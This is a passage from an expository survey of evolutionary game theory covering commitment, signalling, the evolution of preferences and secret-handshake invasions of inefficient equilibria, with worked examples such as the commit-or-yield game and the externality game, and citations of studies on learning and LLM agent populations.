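# Commitment, signalling and inefficient equilibria among learning agents

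## What it means for copied agents to commit, signal and get stuck

In game theory, a commitment is a choice that removes or penalises some of the chooser's later options, so that others who see it may adjust their own choices. For example, a union leader might publicly promise a strike if the wage offer is below a certain level, or a firm might negotiate through a program that cannot go below a set minimum price. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because others imitate them.

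A commitment often benefits the agent that makes it, whether that agent is a person, animal, firm or program. If others copy successful agents, commitments spread. But two agents that have committed to incompatible demands get nothing from each other, and this happens more often as commitments become more common. So a habit of committing that spread because it benefited individual agents can leave everybody, including those who have it, worse off than before it appeared.

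### Giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling made the original observation, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), that a bargainer can gain by having fewer choices. He imagines a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and a seller who knows it. The buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying at $18,000 would cost him $23,000, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

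The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. A seller who can find the third party may offer them a small sum to release the buyer, and bargaining then resumes among all three.

Commitment can lead to an impasse when both sides are able to commit. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller bargaining by letter, each able to sign a binding final demand before the other's letter arrives. If both sign, there is no sale. He thought the prospect of such a stalemate would deter people from committing, which is plausible for bargainers who think about what the other is about to do. Agents whose strategies spread by copying past success need not think ahead in this way, so nothing curbs commitment among them until impasses have begun to lower its payoff.

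Commitment can also help both sides. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, compare two games. In their ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of 4 euros, and the responder can accept it or leave both with nothing. A responder known to refuse anything under 2 gets 2, while one who cared only about money would get 0 or 1, so the proposer gets that much less. In their trust game, the first player can send 3 euros, which are doubled to 6, and the second player decides how much to return. Without commitment, the second player would keep everything, so the first sends nothing. If the second player is visibly committed to returning 4, the first ends with 4 instead of 3 and the second with 2 instead of 0. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that commitments that hurt the common good can also evolve.

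Some researchers use "commitment" for a more mutual arrangement. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models a firm that proposes that it and a rival adopt different technologies. The firm pays a cost to set up the deal and collects compensation if the rival accepts and then breaks it. The deal fits the definition above because it penalises later options, but unlike Schelling's bet, it needs the other party's consent.

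A commitment can influence others only if they notice it, so agents need signals. A signal is an observable act or mark that others use to predict how an agent will behave. It need not bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the simplest model. One player sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other sees only the signal and picks one of two responses. Both earn 1 if the response fits the state and 0 otherwise. Neither signal has any natural connection with either state, so a population can settle on either of two codes, and each works as long as everyone uses it.

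Those players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, but bargainers often have one. An agent that looks committed but would back down if pressed wins the same concessions as a truly committed agent and avoids the impasses. Akdeniz and van Veelen grant that this possibility threatens their account. They set the problem aside and point to experiments in which people turn down unfair offers at their own expense, which is evidence that people can commit, but not of how they do it.

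### The commit-or-yield game

Suppose agents meet in random pairs. Before each meeting, each agent either commits to a large demand or stays ready to yield. The table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

| Own choice | Other yields | Other has committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | 3 | 1 |
| Commit | 5 | 0 |

Two yielders split 6 evenly. A committed agent takes 5 from a yielder and leaves 1, which the yielder accepts because 1 is better than nothing. Two committed agents get nothing. (The committed agent is a simple case of an obstinate bargainer, one whose demand does not depend on the opponent. A responsive bargainer, which recognises the opponent's strategy and makes the best reply, would be sharper than the yielder here, since the best reply to a yielder is to demand 5.)

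Let p be the share of the population that has committed. A committed agent meets a yielder with probability 1 − p, so it earns 5(1 − p) on average. A yielder earns 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p. When one agent in a hundred has committed, committing earns 4.95 and yielding earns 2.98, so agents that copy success will copy the commitment. When nine in ten have committed, committing earns 0.50 and yielding earns 1.20, so they will copy yielding. The two payoffs are equal when 5(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, which gives p = 2/3. At that point everybody earns 5/3, or about 1.67, compared with 3 before anyone committed.

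The missing 1.33 is lost entirely in meetings between two committed agents, which make up p² of all meetings. A committed agent and a yielder still share 6 between them, so their meeting changes who gets the money but not the total. The average payoff is therefore 3(1 − p²), which falls with every additional commitment, including the first. At the resting point, four in nine meetings end in impasse. The early committers did well for a while, but a committed agent now earns barely more than half of what a yielder earned before anyone committed.

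This game is the base game because its payoffs determine which agents succeed and get copied. Biologists call its general form Hawk-Dove, and others call it Chicken or the Snowdrift game.

### Equilibrium, efficiency and stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can earn more by changing only its own. The commit-or-yield game has three equilibria for a single pair. In two of them, one player commits and the other yields, and in the third, each commits with probability 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only the third for Hawk-Dove, which is correct only if both players must use the same strategy. When interchangeable agents are paired at random, they have no way to settle who commits and who yields, so the population ends up at the 2/3 mixture.

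An outcome is inefficient if some other outcome would be better for some of the parties counted and worse for none, so efficiency depends on who is counted. For one pair, an impasse is inefficient because both agents would do better under any agreement. The 5–1 split is efficient, though unequal, because the only way to help the yielder is to take from the committed agent. For the whole population, the state with two thirds committed is inefficient because every agent would earn more if all yielded. When two sellers keep prices high, there may be no way to make one better off without hurting the other. If their customers are also counted, the same prices can be inefficient, because some sales that would benefit both buyer and seller never happen.

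Being an equilibrium is not enough to keep a strategy in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which two players who both choose the first option get 2 each, and every other combination gives 1 each. If everyone chooses the second option, nobody gains by switching alone. Nobody loses either, though. A few agents can drift to the first option, and when two of them meet they earn 2 and begin to spread. (A secret handshake, by which rare newcomers recognise and favour each other, makes use of the same weakness.)

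Biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter standard, the evolutionarily stable strategy. No alternative can do better against such a strategy than the strategy does against itself. If an alternative does equally well, the strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. A neutrally stable strategy meets the same first condition, but in the second it only has to do at least as well as the alternative. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) gives both definitions and argues that a lasting convention should be at least neutrally stable, because otherwise a few experimenters can take over.

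Committing with probability 2/3 passes the strict test. Every strategy earns 5/3 against it, so the result depends on the second comparison, which is how well the established strategy and the newcomers each do against newcomers. If newcomers commit with some other probability q, the established strategy earns 13/3 − 4q against them, and they earn 3 − 3q² against each other. The difference is 3(q − 2/3)², which is positive for any q other than 2/3. The clearest case is agents who never commit, who earn 3 against each other while the established strategy earns 4.33 against them.

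That is lock-in: a poor state that persists because no single agent, or small group of new agents, gains by leaving it.

### How a strategy spreads

Agents can copy success in several ways. The standard mathematical model is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the strategy's payoff and the population average. In the commit-or-yield game this gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 3p), so p rises when it is between 0 and two thirds and falls when it is between two thirds and 1. This equation results, for example, when each agent picks another at random and, if the other earned more, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Since agents can only copy strategies already in use, an all-yield population stays that way until some agent commits.

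A cruder rule is to copy whoever does best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* describe a grid model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours, then adopts the most successful neighbour's strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Replicator dynamics always eliminates cooperation in this game once some defectors are present. On the grid, cooperators die out when defecting against a cooperator earns 2.8 and survive when it earns 1.2, with mutual cooperation earning 1.1 in both cases.

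Strategies can also spread by replacement, without any agent deciding anything. Each step of the Moran process, a model from population genetics, copies one agent, chosen with a probability that rises with its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Agents with low payoffs are seldom copied, so their strategies tend to disappear.

With AI products, the users may do the copying rather than the agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each run an assistant built on a large language model. Users tell each other which model they use, whether they told it to be selfish or to serve the group, and roughly how satisfied they are. They can copy each other's model and instruction, but not the assistant's actual strategy, which most users never see.

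These simulated users follow the Fermi rule, which turns up throughout this field. An agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b(other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number b sets how strongly payoffs matter. At b = 0, the probability of copying is one half whoever earned more, so strategies drift at random. When b is large, agents almost always copy those who did better and almost never copy those who did worse. A yielder earning 3 who looks at a committed agent earning 5 switches with probability 0.55 at b = 0.1, 0.88 at b = 1, and almost 1 at b = 10. The effect of b also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Willis and colleagues set b to 1 but rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so a user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest only 73% of the time.

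In a large population, b changes how fast the commit-or-yield game reaches its resting point of two thirds committed, but not the resting point itself. Small populations behave differently. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) shows that if no new strategies arrive, chance eventually leads any finite population to a state where all agents do the same thing, though this may take an extremely long time. Because yielders are the minority at the resting point, under strong selection the population is much more likely to end with everyone committed and earning zero. A single new yielder would then earn 1 and start the recovery.

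Finally, an agent can learn from its own experience and copy nobody. One might expect that to come to much the same thing, but it need not. Consider a group of four in which each may pay 1 into a pot that is multiplied by five and shared equally. Paying in returns 1.25 to the payer, so everyone should do it. Yet anyone who holds back receives the same share and keeps the 1 as well, so in any mixed group those who hold back are ahead. An agent that asks "what would I have earned had I paid?" will pay. An agent that copies whoever is ahead will not. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove a general version: where every defector out-earns every cooperator, a broad class of pure copying rules, the Moran process and the Fermi rule among them, keeps the long-run share of cooperators at or below one half, even if cooperating would raise each agent's own payoff. (The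 theorem assumes that random switches favour neither action.)

A result obtained under one replacement rule may not hold under another. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that strategies written by language models still tend to cooperate under Moran replacement in populations of 12, whereas Willis and colleagues find that selfish instructions take over in larger groups. It is unclear whether the rule or the population size explains the difference, and the two studies also used different games.

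Payoff-biased copying, in which agents or their users adopt the strategies of those who earn more, is also an assumption. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents outside the laboratory and found that they copied whatever was visible and recent. Models of this copying that had no term for success reproduced most of the pattern. Researchers therefore need to check for payoff-biased copying in each setting.

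### Three kinds of loss

A population can do worse than it might in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One way to get stuck is to reach a poor state that is stable. The commit-or-yield mixture is an example, and dividing a cake of ten slices gives another. Two agents each demand a number of slices, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. One stable outcome is that everyone demands five. Another is a mixture in which two thirds demand four and one third demand six, and agents get four slices on average. A newcomer who demands five in that mixture averages only 3.33, so a small number of fair agents cannot spread. In simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the population reached the fair outcome from about 62% of starting points. Because the fair outcome is stable, a big enough push towards it would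 last. Commit-or-yield has no good stable state, so if everyone were reset to yielding, commitment would spread again from the first agent to commit.

Another is a good state that repeatedly breaks down. When the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma many times, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other agent's last move) can keep defectors out. But in a population of reciprocators, agents that always cooperate do equally well, so they can spread by chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how this makes the population easier to exploit, until defectors take over. The collapse may not be permanent. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) finds lasting cycles in which cooperation returns after a period of defection. Observing such a population at a single moment is misleading, so it is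 more useful to measure the share of time it spends in each state.

The last is a wasteful path to a final state. Dutta (2024) builds on Schelling with a model of two bargainers who find it costly to back down from their demands. Some of its equilibria begin with incompatible demands and delay, and end only after costly concessions. The final agreement may look sensible, so measuring only the agreement would miss what the parties lost through delay and concessions.

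Mathematical theory can show exactly which assumptions lead to which of these losses. Computer simulations extend the theory to populations too complicated to solve on paper. Researchers can also train reinforcement learning agents, programs that adjust their behaviour to rewards, so that strategies are learned rather than written by hand. Experiments with people and language models test whether real decision-makers behave the way the models require. Observing deployed pricing systems and AI agents comes closest to the cases people worry about, but it gives researchers the least control, which makes causes hardest to isolate.

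## Theory of preferences that work as commitments

In the commit-or-yield game, agents copied the act of committing. A preference can also act as a commitment. A bargainer who hates being cheated does not need to bet with a third party to commit herself. If the other side knows that she would rather walk away than take a bad offer, she gets a better offer, and the other side cannot pay anyone to release her from that preference. Such a preference can spread by copying, as committing did, if those who hold it earn more.

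Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a method for studying this in 1992, which others now call the indirect evolutionary approach. As Wang and Wu (2026) describe it in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Each agent has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. When two agents meet, each knows what the other wants and chooses the action that best serves its own wants, so they play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their utility functions. Their actions also determine their payoffs in the base game, and only these payoffs affect whose preferences spread. An agent that loves giving money away may therefore get an outcome it likes, but few others will imitate it if its payoff is low.

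According to Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), the usual justification for assuming equilibrium play is that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences. Agents therefore settle into best replies to each other long before selection changes the mix of preferences.

### The externality game

The best-known example is in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994). Two agents choose numbers x and y. The first earns x(m + ky − x) and the second earns y(m + kx − y), where m is positive and k measures how much each agent's action helps or harms the other.

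Two familiar markets fit this formula. If k is positive, x and y can be the prices of two rival sellers with no costs. The first seller sells m + ky − x units, so it gains when its rival raises its price. If k is negative, x and y can be the quantities that two firms sell, and each extra unit from one lowers the price the other can get.

Suppose the first agent values the other's payoff with weight a. It chooses x to maximise

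x(m + ky − x) + a·y(m + kx − y).

An agent with a positive weight is altruistic, one with a negative weight is spiteful, and one with a = 0 is selfish. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

m + ky − 2x + aky = 0, or x = (m + k(1 + a)y)/2.

If the second agent has weight b, the same calculation gives y = (m + k(1 + b)x)/2. So whenever the first agent raises x by one unit, the second changes y by s = k(1 + b)/2.

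Which weight would earn the first agent most in the base game? Its weight affects the opponent only by changing x, so the best weight is the one that leads it to the most profitable x, allowing for the opponent's reaction. That x satisfies

m + ky − 2x + kxs = 0.

This matches the agent's own condition when ay = sx. In a population where everyone has the same weight, x equals y and b equals a, which leaves a = s = k(1 + a)/2. Solving for a gives

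a = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight therefore equals the slope of the opponent's reply. An agent does best by caring about its opponent exactly as much as the opponent responds to it, and by being spiteful if the opponent responds by retreating.

Bester and Güth wrote the preference differently, with one weight on the agent's own payoff and the remainder on the other's. Alger and Weibull report that the stable weights in that notation are 1 − k/2 and k/2, and dividing the second by the first gives k/(2 − k) again. (Their survey also gives k/2 for the form used here, but this omits the division.) Bester and Güth allowed only selfish and altruistic preferences, so they missed the spiteful half of the result, as Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out in 2000.

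The table gives some values for m = 1. The last column shows the most each agent could earn if both chose the same action.

| k | Stable weight | Payoff if all are selfish | Payoff at the stable weight | Best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.826 | 1.994 | 2.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| −1.5 | −0.43 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

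With k = 0.5, selfish agents each choose 0.667. An altruist chooses a higher number, which slightly reduces its earnings, but its opponent then raises its own number and the altruist earns more overall. Once altruism has spread, everybody chooses 0.75 and earns more. With k = −0.5, selfish agents each choose 0.4. A spiteful agent chooses a higher number, its opponent responds with a lower one, and the spiteful agent earns more overall. But when everybody is spiteful, nobody lowers their number further than anyone else. They all choose 0.417, although they would have earned the most by all choosing 0.333.

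A selfish population loses a fraction k²/(2 − k)² of the best payoff, and a population at the stable weight loses k²/4. The second loss is smaller when k is positive and larger when k is negative. As k approaches −2, a population at the stable weight loses nearly all of the best payoff to spite. As k approaches 1, the stable weight approaches 1, which is the efficient weight, but the payoff approaches only three quarters of the best one, because small differences in weight have large effects on behaviour when k is that high. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton remark in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the stable outcome approaches efficiency in this limit, which is true of the weight but not of the payoff.

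The results above include only the two agents' payoffs. If the agents are sellers setting prices, their "altruism" raises prices from 0.667 to 0.75, which benefits them and harms their customers. If they are firms choosing quantities, spite makes them sell more, and the price falls from 0.4 to 0.375. This is inefficient for the two firms, but their customers benefit from the lower price.

In this game k determines both whether an action helps the other agent and whether the other agent responds by doing more or less. In other games these two effects can vary independently, and whether the result is altruism or spite depends on the response. Bester and Güth therefore describe the contrast in terms of strategic complements (one agent doing more makes the other want to do more) and strategic substitutes (it makes the other want to do less). According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*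 (2012), a general increase in altruism can lower the group's total payoff only if the equilibrium strategies are unstable.

A population need not settle on a single weight. In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña model agents who contribute to a common good and whose weights spread by payoff-biased copying. They find that the population can split into groups with different weights. Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, finds a stable mixture of altruists and envious people that does better in contests than a population of narrowly rational people.

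### Almost any bias can pay

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that the result holds without the convenient formula and for biases other than altruism and spite. In almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every kind of bias, some degree of the bias earns its holder more than having none, provided that others can see it.

The externality game shows why. With k = −0.5 again, a selfish population chooses 0.4, and a single agent with weight −0.2 introduced into it chooses 0.421. If its opponent did not react, this departure from the best choice would lower its payoff by 0.00044. But the opponent cuts its own number to 0.395, which raises the spiteful agent's payoff by 0.00111. With weight −0.1, the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.00011, while the gain falls only by about half, to 0.00054. Near an agent's best choice, the loss shrinks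 roughly with the square of the deviation, whereas the opponent's reaction shrinks only in proportion to it. So a sufficiently small bias in the right direction raises the agent's payoff unless the opponent's reaction has no effect on that payoff, and most of the proof shows that such cases are exceptional.

A population that starts with every degree of the bias will therefore not converge on agents who simply maximise their payoffs. Under some technical conditions, this holds for any selection process in which higher earners gain population share at the expense of lower earners. The theorem does not establish which bias takes over or whether the population is better off with it.

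Heifetz and colleagues also use the same payoff formula to study a different bias, in which agents misjudge their own prospects and act as if m were larger or smaller than it is. The stable error is k²m/(4 − 2k − k²), which is positive whether k is positive or negative. With m = 1, agents overrate m by 0.091 when k = 0.5 and by 0.053 when k = −0.5. This overconfidence raises each agent's payoff from 0.444 to 0.463 in the first case and lowers it from 0.160 to 0.155 in the second. An overconfident agent doesn't care about its opponent's payoff, but the opponent responds much as it would to an altruistic or spiteful agent, because it expects the same behaviour.

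The theorem implies that, in almost every game of this kind, a player gains by acting through a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. A firm that chooses a pricing algorithm is in much the same position.

The proof does not carry over to games with only a few possible actions, because a slight bias may not change what an agent does, although a strong one can. Suppose selfish agents play the commit-or-yield game and can see each other's preferences. Two selfish agents still earn 1.67 each on average. If one of them instead faces an agent that likes committing for its own sake and always commits, the selfish agent sees this and yields, and the committed agent earns 5.

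Alger and Weibull analyse the commit-or-yield game with every payoff lowered by 1. Drawing on earlier work by Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull, they find a stable mixture in which ten agents in thirteen are the aggressive type and the rest are selfish. With the original payoffs, both types then earn 15/13, or about 1.15. The survey describes behaviour in this mixture as the same as in the ordinary equilibrium, but its numbers imply that about 62% of meetings end in impasse, up from 44%. The population is worse off than if nobody could see anyone's preferences, because agents that can recognise a committed opponent and yield to it make commitment profitable.

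### Preferences that others cannot see

A hidden preference changes only its holder's behaviour. If the agent with weight −0.2 again joins selfish agents who choose 0.4, but they cannot see its spite, it chooses 0.42 and they still choose 0.4. It earns 0.1596, where a selfish agent in its place would earn 0.1600. Selfishness also spreads in a population of spiteful agents who cannot identify a selfish newcomer. They choose 0.417 and earn 0.1563, while the newcomer chooses 0.396 and earns 0.1567.

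Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, studied the general form of this question in 2001. Heifetz and colleagues summarise both papers as showing that maximising one's own payoff is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely unobservable. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable when agents have incomplete information about each other.

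These results assume a large population whose members meet at random. If agents with a rare preference meet each other more often than they would by chance, preferences other than selfishness can spread even when no one can see them. Letting agents choose their partners may have this effect. Wang and Wu describe agents who get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind and who, when they do, try to maximise the pair's total payoff. In their model, such agents seek each other out and do at least as well as any competitor, even though preferences are private at the start.

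The mechanism does not always need agents to observe each other's preferences perfectly. In the overconfidence example, the bias survives when agents observe preferences with limited error, and also when preferences stay hidden in some fraction of meetings. Heifetz and colleagues could not prove this for games in general, because noisy observation usually leaves many possible equilibria and a small bias might shift play from one to another.

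Deception is a harder problem than noise. An agent can pretend to want cooperation and then defect, as Heller and Mohlin point out in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), just as a bargainer can pretend to be committed. Schelling's seller could ask to see the buyer's bet, but preferences are harder to check. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that preferences are visible. In support, they cite earlier results in which, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs come to predict each other correctly. They acknowledge that visibility is still a substantial assumption, since players often have reasons to mislead each other about what they want.

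### Agents that refuse to respond

Even a perfectly visible preference achieves nothing against an opponent that will not react to it. In the models of Bester and Güth and of Possajennikov, every agent reacts, because each always makes its best reply to what it expects the other to do. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this leaves agents open to exploitation. When k = −0.5 and a selfish agent meets one with weight −0.2, the selfish agent cuts its number from 0.4 to 0.395. It gets 0.1558 and the spiteful agent gets 0.1607, whereas two selfish agents would get 0.1600 each. The spiteful agent gains only because it can count on the selfish agent to make its best reply, which is to back off.

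Now suppose an agent that always chooses 0.4 replaces the selfish agent, and everybody knows this. The spiteful agent chooses 0.42 and earns 0.1596, less than it would have earned by being selfish. These numbers are the same as for hidden spite, because an opponent that ignores a commitment behaves just like one that cannot see it. The fixed-action agent earns 0.1560, hardly more than the 0.1558 that the selfish agent got by giving way. So ignoring a commitment helps very little once the other side has made it, and most of the protection comes from leaving the other side with nothing to gain by making it.

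DiGiovanni and colleagues add every kind of fixed-action agent to the model and ask which strategies are then stable. They consider symmetric two-player games in which each pair of preferences leads to a single equilibrium and each agent always has a single best reply. In the externality game, two strategies are neutrally stable. One is the earlier answer, a responsive agent with weight k/(2 − k). The other is an agent that always plays the action selfish agents would play against each other (0.4 when k = −0.5). Neither is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because each has a rival that does equally well.

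In a population of responsive agents at the stable weight of −0.2, agents reply to a newcomer's action in the same way whether it comes from a preference or a fixed rule. The stable weight already produces the most profitable action against them, so no fixed rule can do better. But an agent that always plays 0.417 ties with them, doing exactly as well both against them and against its own kind. In a population that always plays 0.4, a responsive selfish agent ties because its best reply to 0.4 is also 0.4.

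A tie allows drift, and in this game drift can change which preferences do better. Suppose a few agents that always play 0.417 have drifted into the spiteful population. Spite gains nothing against them. An agent slightly less spiteful than the rest does better against them and loses almost nothing against the others, for the same reason that small biases barely reduce payoffs in the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues. Spite therefore begins to erode. The opposite can happen in the population that always plays 0.4. Once some responsive selfish agents have drifted in, a slightly spiteful agent can exploit them while losing almost nothing against the others. The stability proofs do not establish how often a population would move in either direction, but they give no reason to expect it to stay where it is.

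Whether fixed actions are good for the population depends on the sign of k. When k = −0.5, agents that all ignore each other earn 0.160 and avoid the losses from spite. When k = 0.5, they earn 0.444, less than the 0.469 that responsive altruists would earn. Neither kind of population reaches the best payoff, so both conflict with a well-known argument that stable outcomes must be efficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize agents for the complexity of their strategies, which answers that argument and breaks the tie between responsive and fixed-action agents.

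## Theory of signals that restore efficiency or fail to

Lock-in persists because newcomers who try something better rarely meet others who do the same. Newcomers who can recognise each other avoid this problem by doing the better thing only among themselves and otherwise behaving like everyone else. Arthur Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, named such recognition the secret handshake. He argued that it can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another one.

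### How the handshake works

Suppose agents meet in pairs and choose between two technologies, A and B. They earn 1 each if both use A, 3 each if both use B, and nothing if they choose differently. Everybody starts with A. Newcomers who simply use B cannot spread while they are few. If their share of the population is e, they earn 3e on average and the incumbents earn 1 − e, so the newcomers earn less when e is below a quarter.

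The threshold disappears if newcomers have a mark that does not lower their payoffs and that incumbents ignore. Newcomers can then use B with anyone who has the mark and A with everyone else. They earn 1 against incumbents and 3 against each other, or 1 + 2e on average, while incumbents still earn 1. Newcomers therefore earn 2e more than incumbents, however few newcomers there are.

The newcomers' advantage is tiny at first, though. Under replicator dynamics, newcomers who start at 1% of the population take about 51 units of time to reach half, and those who start at 0.1% take about 502. A strategy with a constant advantage of 2 would take 2.3 and 3.5 units from the same starting shares. A single newcomer has no advantage because there is nobody to share the handshake with, so getting from one newcomer to several takes luck.

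Incumbents can also block the handshake. Heller and Mohlin recount two problems that Karl Wärneryd and Karl Schlag, among others, raised in the 1990s. Incumbents may already use every available signal, leaving none for newcomers, or they may react to an unfamiliar signal in a way that hurts the sender. Suppose agents can refuse to deal, which leaves both sides with nothing, and incumbents refuse anyone with the mark. Newcomers then earn only 3e, and the threshold of a quarter applies again. This hostility does not lower incumbents' payoffs as long as nobody carries the mark, so it can spread or disappear by drift.

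Nobody gains by cheating in the A-and-B game, because B is the best reply to B, but cheating does help in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual defection and 3 from mutual cooperation, while a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Newcomers who cooperate only with agents showing the mark can invade as before. But once they are common, an agent that shows the mark and then defects gets 4 against them, while they get 3 against each other. Robson therefore found that the handshake helps only temporarily when the game is played once. He thought it made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game, which is hard to reconcile with later work on cycles of cooperation and collapse.

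*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) shows that defection returns and the old mark becomes worthless after the impostors arrive, but newcomers with a different mark can then restart cooperation. As mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average, as one would expect if each phase lasts until a single rare mutation ends it. With more frequent mutations, cooperation can last for long periods in the simulations. There is generally more cooperation when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating adds little, although in some cases a larger reward for cheating raised the level of cooperation.

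### Preferences as signals

A preference can serve as the mark if others can see it. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that if every possible preference can arise and agents see each other's preferences, a stable population must be efficient. Efficient here means that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. This definition counts only the players' payoffs.

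The argument relies on newcomers that are indifferent among all outcomes, so every action is a best reply for them. A newcomer and an incumbent can therefore play exactly as two incumbents would, while two newcomers can both choose the efficient action. Newcomers do as well as incumbents against incumbents and better against other newcomers. Their indifference has the same function as the signal in the secret handshake, and it lets them invade the spiteful population in the externality game. Earlier models did not capture this because they allowed only preferences that put some weight on the opponent's payoff, which excluded indifferent agents.

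Visible preferences also deal with impostors. Imagine a prisoner's dilemma population whose members like to cooperate with cooperators and to defect against anyone else. A selfish newcomer cannot pass as one of them, since they can see what it wants, so they defect and it gets 1 instead of 4. (Programs that can read each other's code may come closer to this than people do.)

This theorem depends heavily on its definition of stability. Once newcomers have arrived, there may be several equilibria in how they and the incumbents treat each other, and a population counts as stable only if it withstands the newcomers in all of them. Heller and Mohlin, who use a similar standard, defend it by arguing that incumbents cannot coordinate on the equilibrium that suits them. But the newcomers cannot do so either, and two indifferent agents could just as well treat each other badly. The theorem therefore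 shows only that newcomers could invade an inefficient population, not that they will.

It also assumes that agents have preferences about actions, not about whom they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics found in 2009 that without this restriction, almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each agent more than the agent could guarantee itself. Agents that care whom they are dealing with can single out strangers for punishment, as the hostile incumbents in the A-and-B game did.

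### Complexity costs

If the effort of telling opponents apart reduces the handshake users' payoff by c per meeting, their advantage in the A-and-B game becomes 2e − c, which is positive only when e exceeds c/2. At c = 0.1, the newcomers would have to start with more than 5% of the population to have an advantage.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use costs like this to respond to the efficiency theorem. They impose a cost on every agent that works out a best reply, but not on fixed-action agents. However small the cost, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always play the action that selfish agents would play against each other. That action is inefficient in the externality game, yet adding indifferent handshakers to the model does not make this strategy unstable. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that these handshakers are more complex than either of the other kinds of agent because they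 have to choose different equilibria for different opponents.

Any cost is enough in this result because the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy allows newcomers to be arbitrarily rare. In a finite population, they can't be rarer than one agent. If two of 1,000 agents playing the A-and-B game are handshakers, each meets the other once in 999 meetings, which adds 0.002 to its average payoff per meeting. A cost of 0.001 would not stop them, but a cost of 0.1 would stop any group of 50 or fewer. So complexity protects a poor state only if its cost exceeds what newcomers gain from meeting each other.

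Complexity costs can even help the newcomers. Heller and Mohlin note that Wärneryd used them in 1998 to get around the problem of incumbents who already use every signal. Presumably, if each signal adds to an agent's complexity costs, agents have a reason to drop signals that achieve nothing, which newcomers can then use.

An agent that plays many games has more to learn if it uses a separate fixed action for each game than if it applies a single preference to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two externality games, one in which actions helped the other agent and one in which they harmed it, and penalised agents for each separate parameter in their strategies. Without a penalty, most populations ended up playing the selfish equilibrium in both games, but with a high enough penalty they settled on a single preference for both. Total payoffs were then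 at their highest when the helpful game was common, but close to their lowest when most games were harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that the penalty required might look unrealistically large, and they only conjecture that it would also keep out handshakers.

### Signals that agents miss or misread

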